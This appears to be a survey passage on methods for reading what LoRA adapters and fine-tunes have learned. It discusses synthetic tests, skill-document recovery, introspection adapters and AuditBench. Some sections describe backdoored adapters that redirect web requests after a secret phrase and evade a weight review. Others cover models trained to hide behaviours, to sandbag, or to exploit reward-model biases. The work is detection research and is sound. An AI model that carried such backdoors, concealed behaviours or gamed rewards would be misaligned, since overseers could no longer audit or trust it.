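Yang and colleagues' main experiment compares a written update with adapters trained on worked solutions, using two spatial tasks. One task is to say whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, or to the left or right of an observer. The other, StepGame, requires combining several statements about relative positions. The written update is a published patch that a language model designed after taking measurements inside Qwen3.5-0.8B. It removes a direction associated with endless repetition from two feed-forward matrices. The last column gives accuracy on a task that none of the updates targeted, which is to identify which of two points on a map is nearer to a third.

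| Model | Observer task | StepGame | Map distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Written patch | 22.1% | 33.7% | 94% |
| Patch with its entries shuffled | 1.6% | 19.8% | not reported |
| Rank-16 LoRA without the patch | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Rank-1 LoRA on top of the patch | 100% | 98.8% | 0–2% |

The patch and the adapters both raised scores on the target tasks, but in different ways. On the observer task, the original model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing its reasoning on at least 126 of 128 questions. With the patch, it reached the limit on about 3. The patch therefore seems to remove an obstacle to reasoning that the model could already do. With a prompt that avoided the repetition, the unpatched model also did about as well as the patched one on map distances.

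The adapters instead gave the model a procedure, which it used on questions where it didn't apply. When given a question about map distances, the model wrote out a StepGame solution and answered with a direction such as "upper-right" rather than B or C.

StepGame provides better evidence than the observer task that two different updates can produce the same skill. On the observer task, always giving the same answer would score 25%, so the patch's 22.1% shows only that the model now finishes its answers. On StepGame, always giving the most common answer would score 19%, well below the patch's 33.7%. A correct explanation of the patch would still be a poor guide to how the adapters work, even though both improve the same score.

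The shuffled patch has the same entries as the real one in different places, so the gain does not come just from changing two matrices by that amount. But shuffling changes the singular values, since it scatters a structured change over many directions. Removing another direction of equal size would have been a closer control. Yang and colleagues also trained each adapter only once, on one small model, so we don't know how much the side effects vary between training runs.

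### Which synthetic findings reappeared in adapters

Researchers can test whether a finding carries over to more realistic adapters by repeating the experiment on them. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, did this for the idea that each task has its own fixed subspace of weight changes. They trained a small transformer on four tasks on digits, such as copying and sorting, then trained it further on one task until it forgot another. They then trained it briefly on the mixture of tasks again to restore the lost skill. The difference between the weights before and after this last step is a known update that restores a known skill.

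They compared two candidate subspaces for that update. The task subspace contains the main directions of the task's gradients, measured once just before recovery. The other contains the first few steps of the recovery. They then repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and the smaller DistilGPT-2.

| Measurement | Synthetic transformer | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of gradient directions per task | 2–8 | 3–8 |
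| Best gain from random changes within the early recovery steps | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| Best gain from random changes within the task subspace | 0.059 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy after ordinary recovery training | 0.30 | 0.098 |
| Accuracy after training confined to the task subspace | 0.10 | 0.090 |

Gradients concentrated in a few directions in both settings, and random changes helped more within the subspace of early recovery steps than within the task subspace. In the adapters, the first 10 of 50 recovery steps spanned a subspace containing about 77% of the update's squared norm, compared with 15% for the task subspace. This comparison favours the early steps because the update is the sum of all 50 steps, including those ten. But if the steps were perpendicular and equally long, the subspace spanned by the first ten would contain only 20%, so most of the 77% reflects how recovery proceeds.

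Confining training to the task subspace reduced the synthetic transformer's final accuracy by two thirds but had almost no effect on the adapters' accuracy. Adapters did much worse when training was confined to the early recovery steps, reaching an accuracy of only 0.049. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko treat confined training as central evidence against a fixed subspace in the synthetic model, but set it aside for the adapters because such training behaves erratically. That objection seems to apply equally to the synthetic model. The random-change results are better evidence because they support the same conclusion in both settings.

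The concentration of gradients was also harder to establish in larger models. With a few dozen gradient samples in a space of billions of dimensions, the estimated number of directions will be small even if the gradients are not concentrated. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore replaced each gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the estimate. For one set of weights in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the real gradients were more concentrated than the random vectors. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate did not distinguish them.

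The adapters were only partly realistic. They were built on pretrained language models, but they learned digit-sequence tasks such as sorting and modular addition, so we can't tell from these results whether the pattern holds for adapters trained on ordinary text.

### Finding a direction and finding its effect

Many synthetic tests score a method by the cosine between the direction it returns and the planted one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that ablating a direction can have no effect even when this cosine is nearly perfect. Bal trained a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. For each of the 22 features, the autoencoder learned a direction with a cosine above 0.9, ignoring sign. But for two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matching autoencoder feature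 was never active when the real feature was present, so ablating it had no effect.

This happened because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, say a along (1, 0) and b along (−1, 0). The autoencoder learned one dictionary feature for both, f = ReLU(h·(1, 0)). When b is present, h = (−1, 0) and f = 0, so there is nothing to ablate. Steering still works, because adding (−1, 0) produces b. In Bal's experiment, steering along the shared directions with the correct sign changed the two inert features 203 and 310 times as much as the other features on average.

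Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of the features recovered by a deliberately degraded dictionary were inert, is misleading. It refers to 17 of 22 matched features, but that type of dictionary recovered only about 11% of features at the 0.9 threshold, so most of the 17 did not count as recovered. In a repeat with more tightly controlled training, 18 features passed the threshold and 3 of them were inert. Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 was inert. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%, and Bal does not expect the rates from the toy network to carry over.

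A weight update can have the same problem. If a researcher plants 10uvᵀ but ordinary activations are orthogonal to v, the SVD will recover u almost perfectly, but deleting the component will change nothing. A test should therefore also check that real inputs activate the planted component, and measure the effect of subtracting the recovered component from ΔW.

### Making planted updates resemble trained ones

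A more informative test would plant content in updates with the same rank, norm and singular values as trained adapters. One way is to take the SVD of a trained adapter and replace one output direction with a chosen unit vector u that is perpendicular to the others, which leaves all three properties unchanged. Replacing the top output direction in some updates and a middle one in others would show whether the method depends on the planted direction being the strongest.

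The SVD can also miss planted directions that overlap, even without noise. Suppose a researcher plants output directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, with equal strength s and perpendicular input directions. The SVD returns neither output direction. It returns (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5 instead, with strengths 1.26s and 0.63s. The stronger one has a cosine of 0.89 with both planted directions, so a lenient threshold would count it as a match for either. A test that plants directions at random will rarely include this problem, because the directions will be almost perpendicular.

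The test also needs updates with nothing planted, because a method that always reports something will find every planted direction. An unmodified trained adapter is not ideal for this, since whatever the method detects in it might really be there. Bulut instead trained 960 clean updates and checked how each one behaved.

For 640 of these updates, some training tasks specified the address ending that the backdoor would have substituted, so the training data contained the suspicious word but no hidden rule. The method flagged only 5 of them. This control shows that the script rarely lists words merely because they were in the training data, but it barely tests whether the judge responds to rules rather than words. As Bulut points out, the suspicious word hardly ever appeared in the script's list for these updates. The original model already used whatever address a task specified, so training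 had little to change. Deleting rows from the list tested the judge more directly. The judge flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the rows that revealed the redirect were deleted, compared with 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows.

The fewer clean updates a test includes, the less precisely it can estimate the false-alarm rate. In a smaller experiment on a one-billion-parameter model, Bulut's method flagged none of 27 clean updates, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

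### Stating the null

For an ordinary adapter, there is no planted answer and usually no clean version. A researcher can still ask whether a component is stronger than one would expect by chance, but "by chance" needs a definition. Ahnouch and Elaachak argue that the null, meaning the procedure that generates comparison updates, is part of the scientific claim. If T is the observed statistic, such as a singular value, and a researcher generates B comparison updates, the p-value is

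p = (1 + number of comparison updates with a statistic of at least T) / (B + 1).

With B = 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

A procedure calibrated on the wrong kind of noise can report structure where there is none. Ahnouch and Elaachak calibrated theirs on independent normal noise, then applied it to several kinds of noise with no planted components. On independent normal noise, it reported at least one component in 9.4% of cases, close to the intended 10%. This rate rose to 43.7% when the noise had heavier tails, 90.4% when it was correlated in blocks, and 98.2% when its variance differed between rows. The noise in a trained update could easily have heavy tails, correlated blocks, or unequal row variances.

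The conclusion a test supports also depends on its null. Comparing an adapter with shuffled copies of itself tests whether its entries are arranged non-randomly, while comparing it with adapters trained on the same task from other seeds tests whether it is unusual for that task. A component that every such adapter learns could be highly significant against the shuffled copies and unremarkable against the other adapters.

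Ahnouch and Elaachak examined 684 adapted matrices from 26 public adapters, mainly by shuffling the LoRA factors. The median matrix had one significant component, whereas keeping 95% of the squared norm would retain three. For four adapters trained on the same task with ranks 1, 8, 16 and 64, the medians were 0, 1, 1 and 2.5, respectively.

The test would have returned zero for the rank-one adapter whatever the adapter contained. A rank-one update is a column b times a row aᵀ, and its only singular value is ‖b‖‖a‖ times the scaling constant. Shuffling the entries of b and a leaves both lengths unchanged, so every comparison update has exactly the observed singular value and p is always 1. Ahnouch and Elaachak accordingly report a smallest p-value of 1 for that adapter. Yet a single component per matrix can do a lot, as Yang and colleagues' rank-one adapter shows.

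At higher ranks, a null that shuffles the factors can also depend on which B and A the adapter's file happens to store. Computing the factors from the SVD before shuffling would remove that dependence when the singular values are distinct, but a rank-one update would still need a different null.

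## Do methods that succeed on purpose-built adapters work on ordinary ones?

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that works very well on one kind of adapter and fails on another. The method is meant to recover a skill document, which is a set of written instructions for a class of tasks such as reviewing code, from a LoRA adapter made from it. Developers increasingly convert skill documents into adapters so that the text doesn't take up space in every prompt.

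### Stored text and learned behaviour

The paper's best method, the Executing Writer, attaches the adapter to its base model and trains a second small adapter on top, so that the combined model writes out the document the first adapter was made from. On 37 skills not used in training, two versions recovered 39% and 44% of the original document's key instructions. The original adapters came from a network that converts documents into weights and had learned to store the documents' text.

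An adapter can also learn a skill without learning to produce the document that describes it. Swadha and colleagues had the base model answer requests with a skill document in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same answers without the document. They call this a behavioural adapter, and use "recitation adapter" for one trained to print the document. The cleanest comparison covers the same 41 skills with both kinds of adapter, using the same base model and writers. At rank 64, the writers recovered 90% to 93% of the prose instructions from recitation adapters and 1% to 2% from behavioural ones.

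The behavioural adapters had nevertheless learned much of the skills. Attached to the base model with no document, they gave 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original document gave. The writers therefore missed skill content that the adapters had learned, which is not very surprising, since they had trained only on adapters that came from stored text. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered 7.3% of the content of eight new skills, compared with 1.2% when given the wrong adapter, but with only eight skills the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.36).

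Ordinary adapters are usually more like behavioural adapters than recitation adapters, because they are trained on examples of a task rather than on a description of what to learn. A high recovery rate on recitation adapters is therefore a poor guide to what a method will recover from ordinary ones.

### The wrong-adapter control

Skill documents resemble one another, so a language model can write a plausible one without learning anything from the adapter. To check for this, Swadha and colleagues reran each method with another skill's adapter and scored the result against the original document.

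| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Executing Writer, with retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Writer given retrieved text only | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Writer given retrieved text and encoded weights (4 billion parameters) | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Writer given retrieved text and encoded weights (8 billion parameters) | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The last two methods use the adapter's weights without running it. A network encodes the weights as a short series of vectors, which go into the writer's prompt along with keywords and instruction lines that another procedure retrieved using the same weights. Replacing the adapter made no difference to the score. Both writers scored about the same as the writer given only the retrieved text, so their output apparently depended on that text and not on the vectors.

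The learned conversion of weights into text failed, but the weights do contain information about the skill. A separate network used only the weights to pick the right document for all 37 skills from 237 candidates. The retrieved text also depends on the weights, and it apparently stayed the same when Swadha and colleagues swapped the encoded adapter. If it had changed too, the score should have fallen to about 1.6%, as it did for the writer with text alone.

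Swadha and colleagues measure how much a method takes from the adapter by

gap = mean of [log p(document | right adapter) − log p(document | wrong adapter)] / number of tokens.

For the encoded weights, the gap was 0.001 nats per token, or about one bit over a document of 1,000 tokens. Identifying one of their 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. For the Executing Writer, the gap was more than 5,000 bits per 1,000 tokens. That figure overstates the adapter's contribution, because a wrong adapter makes the model write a different document and so lowers the probability of the right one. The right adapter improved on no adapter by about 2,000 bits.

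For the same reason, a near-zero score with the wrong adapter shows that the output depends on the adapter, but the difference between the scores with the right and wrong adapters doesn't measure how useful the method is. A better baseline for usefulness is to return the training document closest to the adapter. This baseline recovered 26.9% of the instructions overall. On the 30 skills with no near-copy in the training set, it recovered 15.3%, while the two Executing Writers recovered 37% and 40%.

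The absolute percentages are less certain than the ranking. A second language model judge scored the Executing Writer's documents at about 60%, and the two judges agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts.

### When does a description come from the adapter?

For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues tried a language model agent that runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks, looks for differences and writes a skill document. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of test games on its own and 58% when given the document, while the adapted model won 81%.

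The 58% success rate is weak evidence that the agent read the adapter successfully. In the control, an agent that examined an adapter from a different task wrote documents that raised the success rate to 52%, and the difference is compatible with zero. When a stronger agent could also test its drafts and see how often they succeeded, it reached 65% with the adapter and 67% without one. The ALFWorld adapter had learned to do household tasks competently, and a capable agent can work out most of that without the adapter.

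The result was different when the adapter's behaviour was hard to guess. For an earlier project, Swadha and colleagues had trained an adapter to convert Docker commands into configuration files that follow arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. Documents written from this adapter gave exactly the right file for 21% of test commands, compared with 0% for documents written from a wrong adapter and 59.5% for the adapter itself. This is good evidence that the method can extract information from an adapter that nobody built to test it, although the adapter does only one narrow task.

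They also trained two ALFWorld adapters with hidden rules. One makes the model enter the command "inventory" just before its winning move, and the other makes it enter "look" after it first picks something up. Agents stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. But when the base model was given the agents' documents, it won while following the rule in only 0.5% of games for the first rule and 5.3% for the second. With a document that stated the rule outright, the rates were still only 3% and 19%, so the base model was mostly failing to follow a correct description. Scoring the descriptions only by their effect on this model would have greatly underestimated them.

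### Where the behaviour sits in the adapter

Swadha and colleagues then kept only part of the first hidden-rule adapter's update and deleted the rest. They tested each version on 60 games.

| Part of the update kept | Games won | Games won while following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90% | 90% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 92% | 92% |
| Attention matrices | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
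| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |

The adapter changes only attention and feed-forward matrices, so keeping one set of changes is the same as deleting the other. The feed-forward changes are therefore sufficient for the model to follow the rule, and close to necessary. Winning depends less on either set, since each alone preserves most of the improvement. The base model won 10% to 16% of development games in other runs. With only the upper-layer changes, the model won far fewer games than with only the middle-layer changes, but it followed the rule in nearly all the games it won.

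These effects are large, but no control experiment deleted an equally large part of the update elsewhere. They also come from one training run. If the adapter had been able to change only attention, it might have learned the rule there.

Changing only the attention matrices can be enough to teach a model a hidden rule: Bulut's adapters did this and redirected web requests on at least 95% of prompts with the secret phrase. Bulut's review of the weight changes caught most of the full fine-tunes with this backdoor but missed all of these adapters because of how it summarises an update.

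Half of the summary describes the last feed-forward block. To produce it, a script feeds the block the embedding of each token in the example answers, once with the original weights and once with the new ones, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. In a backdoored full fine-tune, the entry for "test", the ending of the correct addresses, typically lists "invalid", the ending that the backdoor substitutes. This half is empty for an adapter that changes only attention, because the feed-forward block stays the same.

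The other half of the summary lists words associated with the strongest singular vectors of each layer's update. The word "invalid" appeared there for 7 of the 48 adapters, but the reviewing model flagged none of those 7. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, so this half can't show whether the update makes a word more or less likely.

The review also did less well on full fine-tunes with other hidden changes than on those with this backdoor. It flagged 6 of 15 that added an extra web request and 2 of 16 with harmful changes that another language model had proposed.

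### Training a model to describe fine-tunes

Instead of designing a summary by hand, researchers can train a reader on many fine-tunes whose content they know. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. For each fine-tune i, with update ΔWᵢ and correct description yᵢ, they train one shared adapter A to minimise

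−log p(yᵢ | question; W₀ + ΔWᵢ + A),

averaged over all the fine-tunes. Only A changes. Afterwards they attach A to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same question.

A was trained on 4,660 rank-one adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic after a secret code. On 100 new adapters, answers about the topic scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the fine-tuned model was asked directly. The score stayed above 4.5 when the secret code was an invisible character, which was not in A's training data.

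The readers almost entirely failed to transfer to another kind of content. Goel and colleagues trained a second reader to state the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22 on that task. The topic reader scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes and the news reader scored 1.22 on the topics, about the same as asking directly. When they trained a reader to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right. They suggest that reporting a topic only requires triggering a version of the behaviour, while finding the code requires working backwards through whatever detects it.

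Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and more varied fine-tunes, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play, and added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over inaccurate ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned not to disclose them. An investigating agent with the introspection adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. The scoring was somewhat lenient, since the agent could make ten guesses.

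The method also worked on fine-tunes unlike those it was trained on. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of them, at least one of five runs identified the loss of refusals, though no run mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits for exploiting the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. With the introspection adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated the underlying aim of getting high scores.

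False reports are the main limitation. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the introspection adapter to the original model, many of its reports described behaviours from the training set that the model did not have. Including harmless role-play in the training examples also lowered the average rate of correct reports about misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. A report can therefore reflect the adapter's own training as well as the fine-tune it describes.

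Other fine-tunes can serve as a control, as a wrong adapter does. For two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of reports mentioned some form of underperformance. The rate was 15.8% for misaligned models that don't underperform, so about half of the apparent signal could be false alarms.

*LoRAcles* (2026) instead uses a reader model to interpret the weights without running the fine-tuned model. According to the model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, the method compresses the weight change into a series of directions and inserts them into the reader's residual stream. The reader was trained on up to 100,000 adapters, each fine-tuned on a small set of ordinary documents rather than on a deliberately planted behaviour, and it learned to answer questions about those documents.

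The resulting readers achieved the best results so far on AuditBench and could sometimes describe backdoor triggers. Swadha and colleagues' failure to convert weights into text was therefore not due to a general limit on reading weights. But the LoRAcles also report behaviours that don't exist and mostly describe the most prominent changes, which, according to the paper, limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

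### Narrow fine-tunes are unusually easy to read

Narrow fine-tuning can leave an easily found trace in a model's activations, even on text unrelated to what the model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones trained on false facts and on bad medical advice. Minder and colleagues averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first five tokens of random web text. They converted this average into related words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

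An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. When every training text is about baking, for example, the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards baking all the time. The earlier reset experiment supports this, and so does training on more varied data. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above the level for identifying the general subject. Part of this effect may be due to the model learning less, since the mixture also weakened the false facts, especially in a Llama model and much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

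Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training on a whole subject area left a partial one. A method could therefore do very well on narrow test models by detecting a constant shift that many ordinary adapters lack. Not every method necessarily relies on this shift. Shenoy and colleagues included models for which only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour, and the rest were ordinary conversations. But a test using only narrow models can't distinguish methods that rely on the shift from those that don't.

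### Tests on more realistic adapters

The strongest positive evidence comes from *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026), which trained readers on adapters for 987 real language tasks, such as translation and text classification. The study removed the task descriptions from the adapters' training prompts, so each adapter had to learn its task from examples. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, readers trained the way Goel and colleagues trained theirs scored 3.9 to 4.6 out of 5 on new adapters, depending on the rank of the adapters they had trained on.

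Boëlle and colleagues improved these scores to between 4.2 and 4.8 by also training on weighted averages of two adapters. The benefit persisted when the new adapters had a different rank, learning rate or length of training.

These are good results on adapters that learned useful tasks, especially since separate training runs can produce quite different updates for the same task. However, for every task in the test, the reader's training had included an adapter trained on other examples of that task. The experiment therefore shows that a reader can recognise a familiar task in a new adapter, but does not show whether it can describe a task that was absent from its training.

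On AuditBench, where the behaviours were new, averaging adapters raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.4 points in the hardest of the four settings. Without averaging, the reader had largely memorised its 520 training models within 300 steps.

An auditor of public adapters often wants to know about side effects, which nobody planted and the training data may not mention. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests, scored how far it complied, and subtracted the original model's score. The correct answer for each category of harm is thus a measured change, whatever the adapter's maker intended. (Some makers may have meant to weaken refusals,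 so not every change is a side effect.)

They then trained two readers to predict whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. One is a standard introspection adapter. The other, DAIA, also receives the fine-tuning adapter's output separately at each layer. The baselines are a probe on the model's activations and always guessing the most common answer in the training data. The table gives accuracy on fine-tunes from makers with no models in the training data.

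| Test | Most common answer | Probe | Standard reader | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, familiar categories | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma, new categories | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The readers transferred to some extent. On familiar categories in Qwen, both beat always guessing the most common answer by at least 7 points. With new models and new categories, DAIA beat that baseline by 8 points in Qwen but only 1 in Gemma. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible answers, DAIA scored 26.3 in Gemma, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so all these comparisons are rather uncertain.

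Yoshida and colleagues also found that both readers wrote better free-form reports than the fine-tuned models did without them. DAIA's reports were consistently better than the standard reader's. A probe can't write such reports, but the table gives little reason to prefer a standard introspection adapter to a probe for a simple safety label.

### Describing a behaviour and identifying its mechanism

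A reader can describe a behaviour correctly without revealing how the adapter produces it. The agents that found the hidden ALFWorld rules had tools for examining internal signals but never used them, relying entirely on the models' behaviour. Their descriptions were correct, but the evidence about which matrices or directions carried the rules came only from separate ablations.

Readers attached to the fine-tuned model have access to its internals, but Goel and colleagues leave open whether theirs primarily interprets weights or activations. A result from Shenoy and colleagues suggests that activations may often be enough. They trained a single constant vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, as a reader, and it made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without a reader. The vector is the same for every fine-tune, so it can't contain the answer for any particular one. It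 presumably steers the model into reporting information already available in its activations.

Yoshida and colleagues used activation patching to find where the readers' judgements form. They chose ten pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier, whose reports had both been correct. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, began the answer with "I became slightly", copied parts of one model's computation into the other, and measured the shift between "safer" and "riskier". Copying the original weights' contribution to late feed-forward blocks, W₀x, had the largest effects. Copying the fine-tuning adapter's own contribution, ΔWx, had a smaller effect, and with the standard reader it sometimes pushed the judgement the wrong way.

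The judgement still depends on the fine-tuning. W₀ and the prompt are the same in both models, so W₀x can differ only because x differs, and that difference must ultimately come from the two fine-tuning adapters. The late layers of the original model are probably converting a difference that arose earlier into the word "safer" or "riskier". The patch also tests only how the model produces its report. The part of the adapter that makes the model comply with more harmful requests could be elsewhere.

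One could test whether a reader relies on the weights that produce a behaviour by removing those weights from the adapter and running the reader again. Deleting the feed-forward half of the first hidden-rule adapter almost entirely stopped the model from following the rule, though it still won most of its games. If a reader still reported the rule after that deletion, it would be relying on some other trace of the training.
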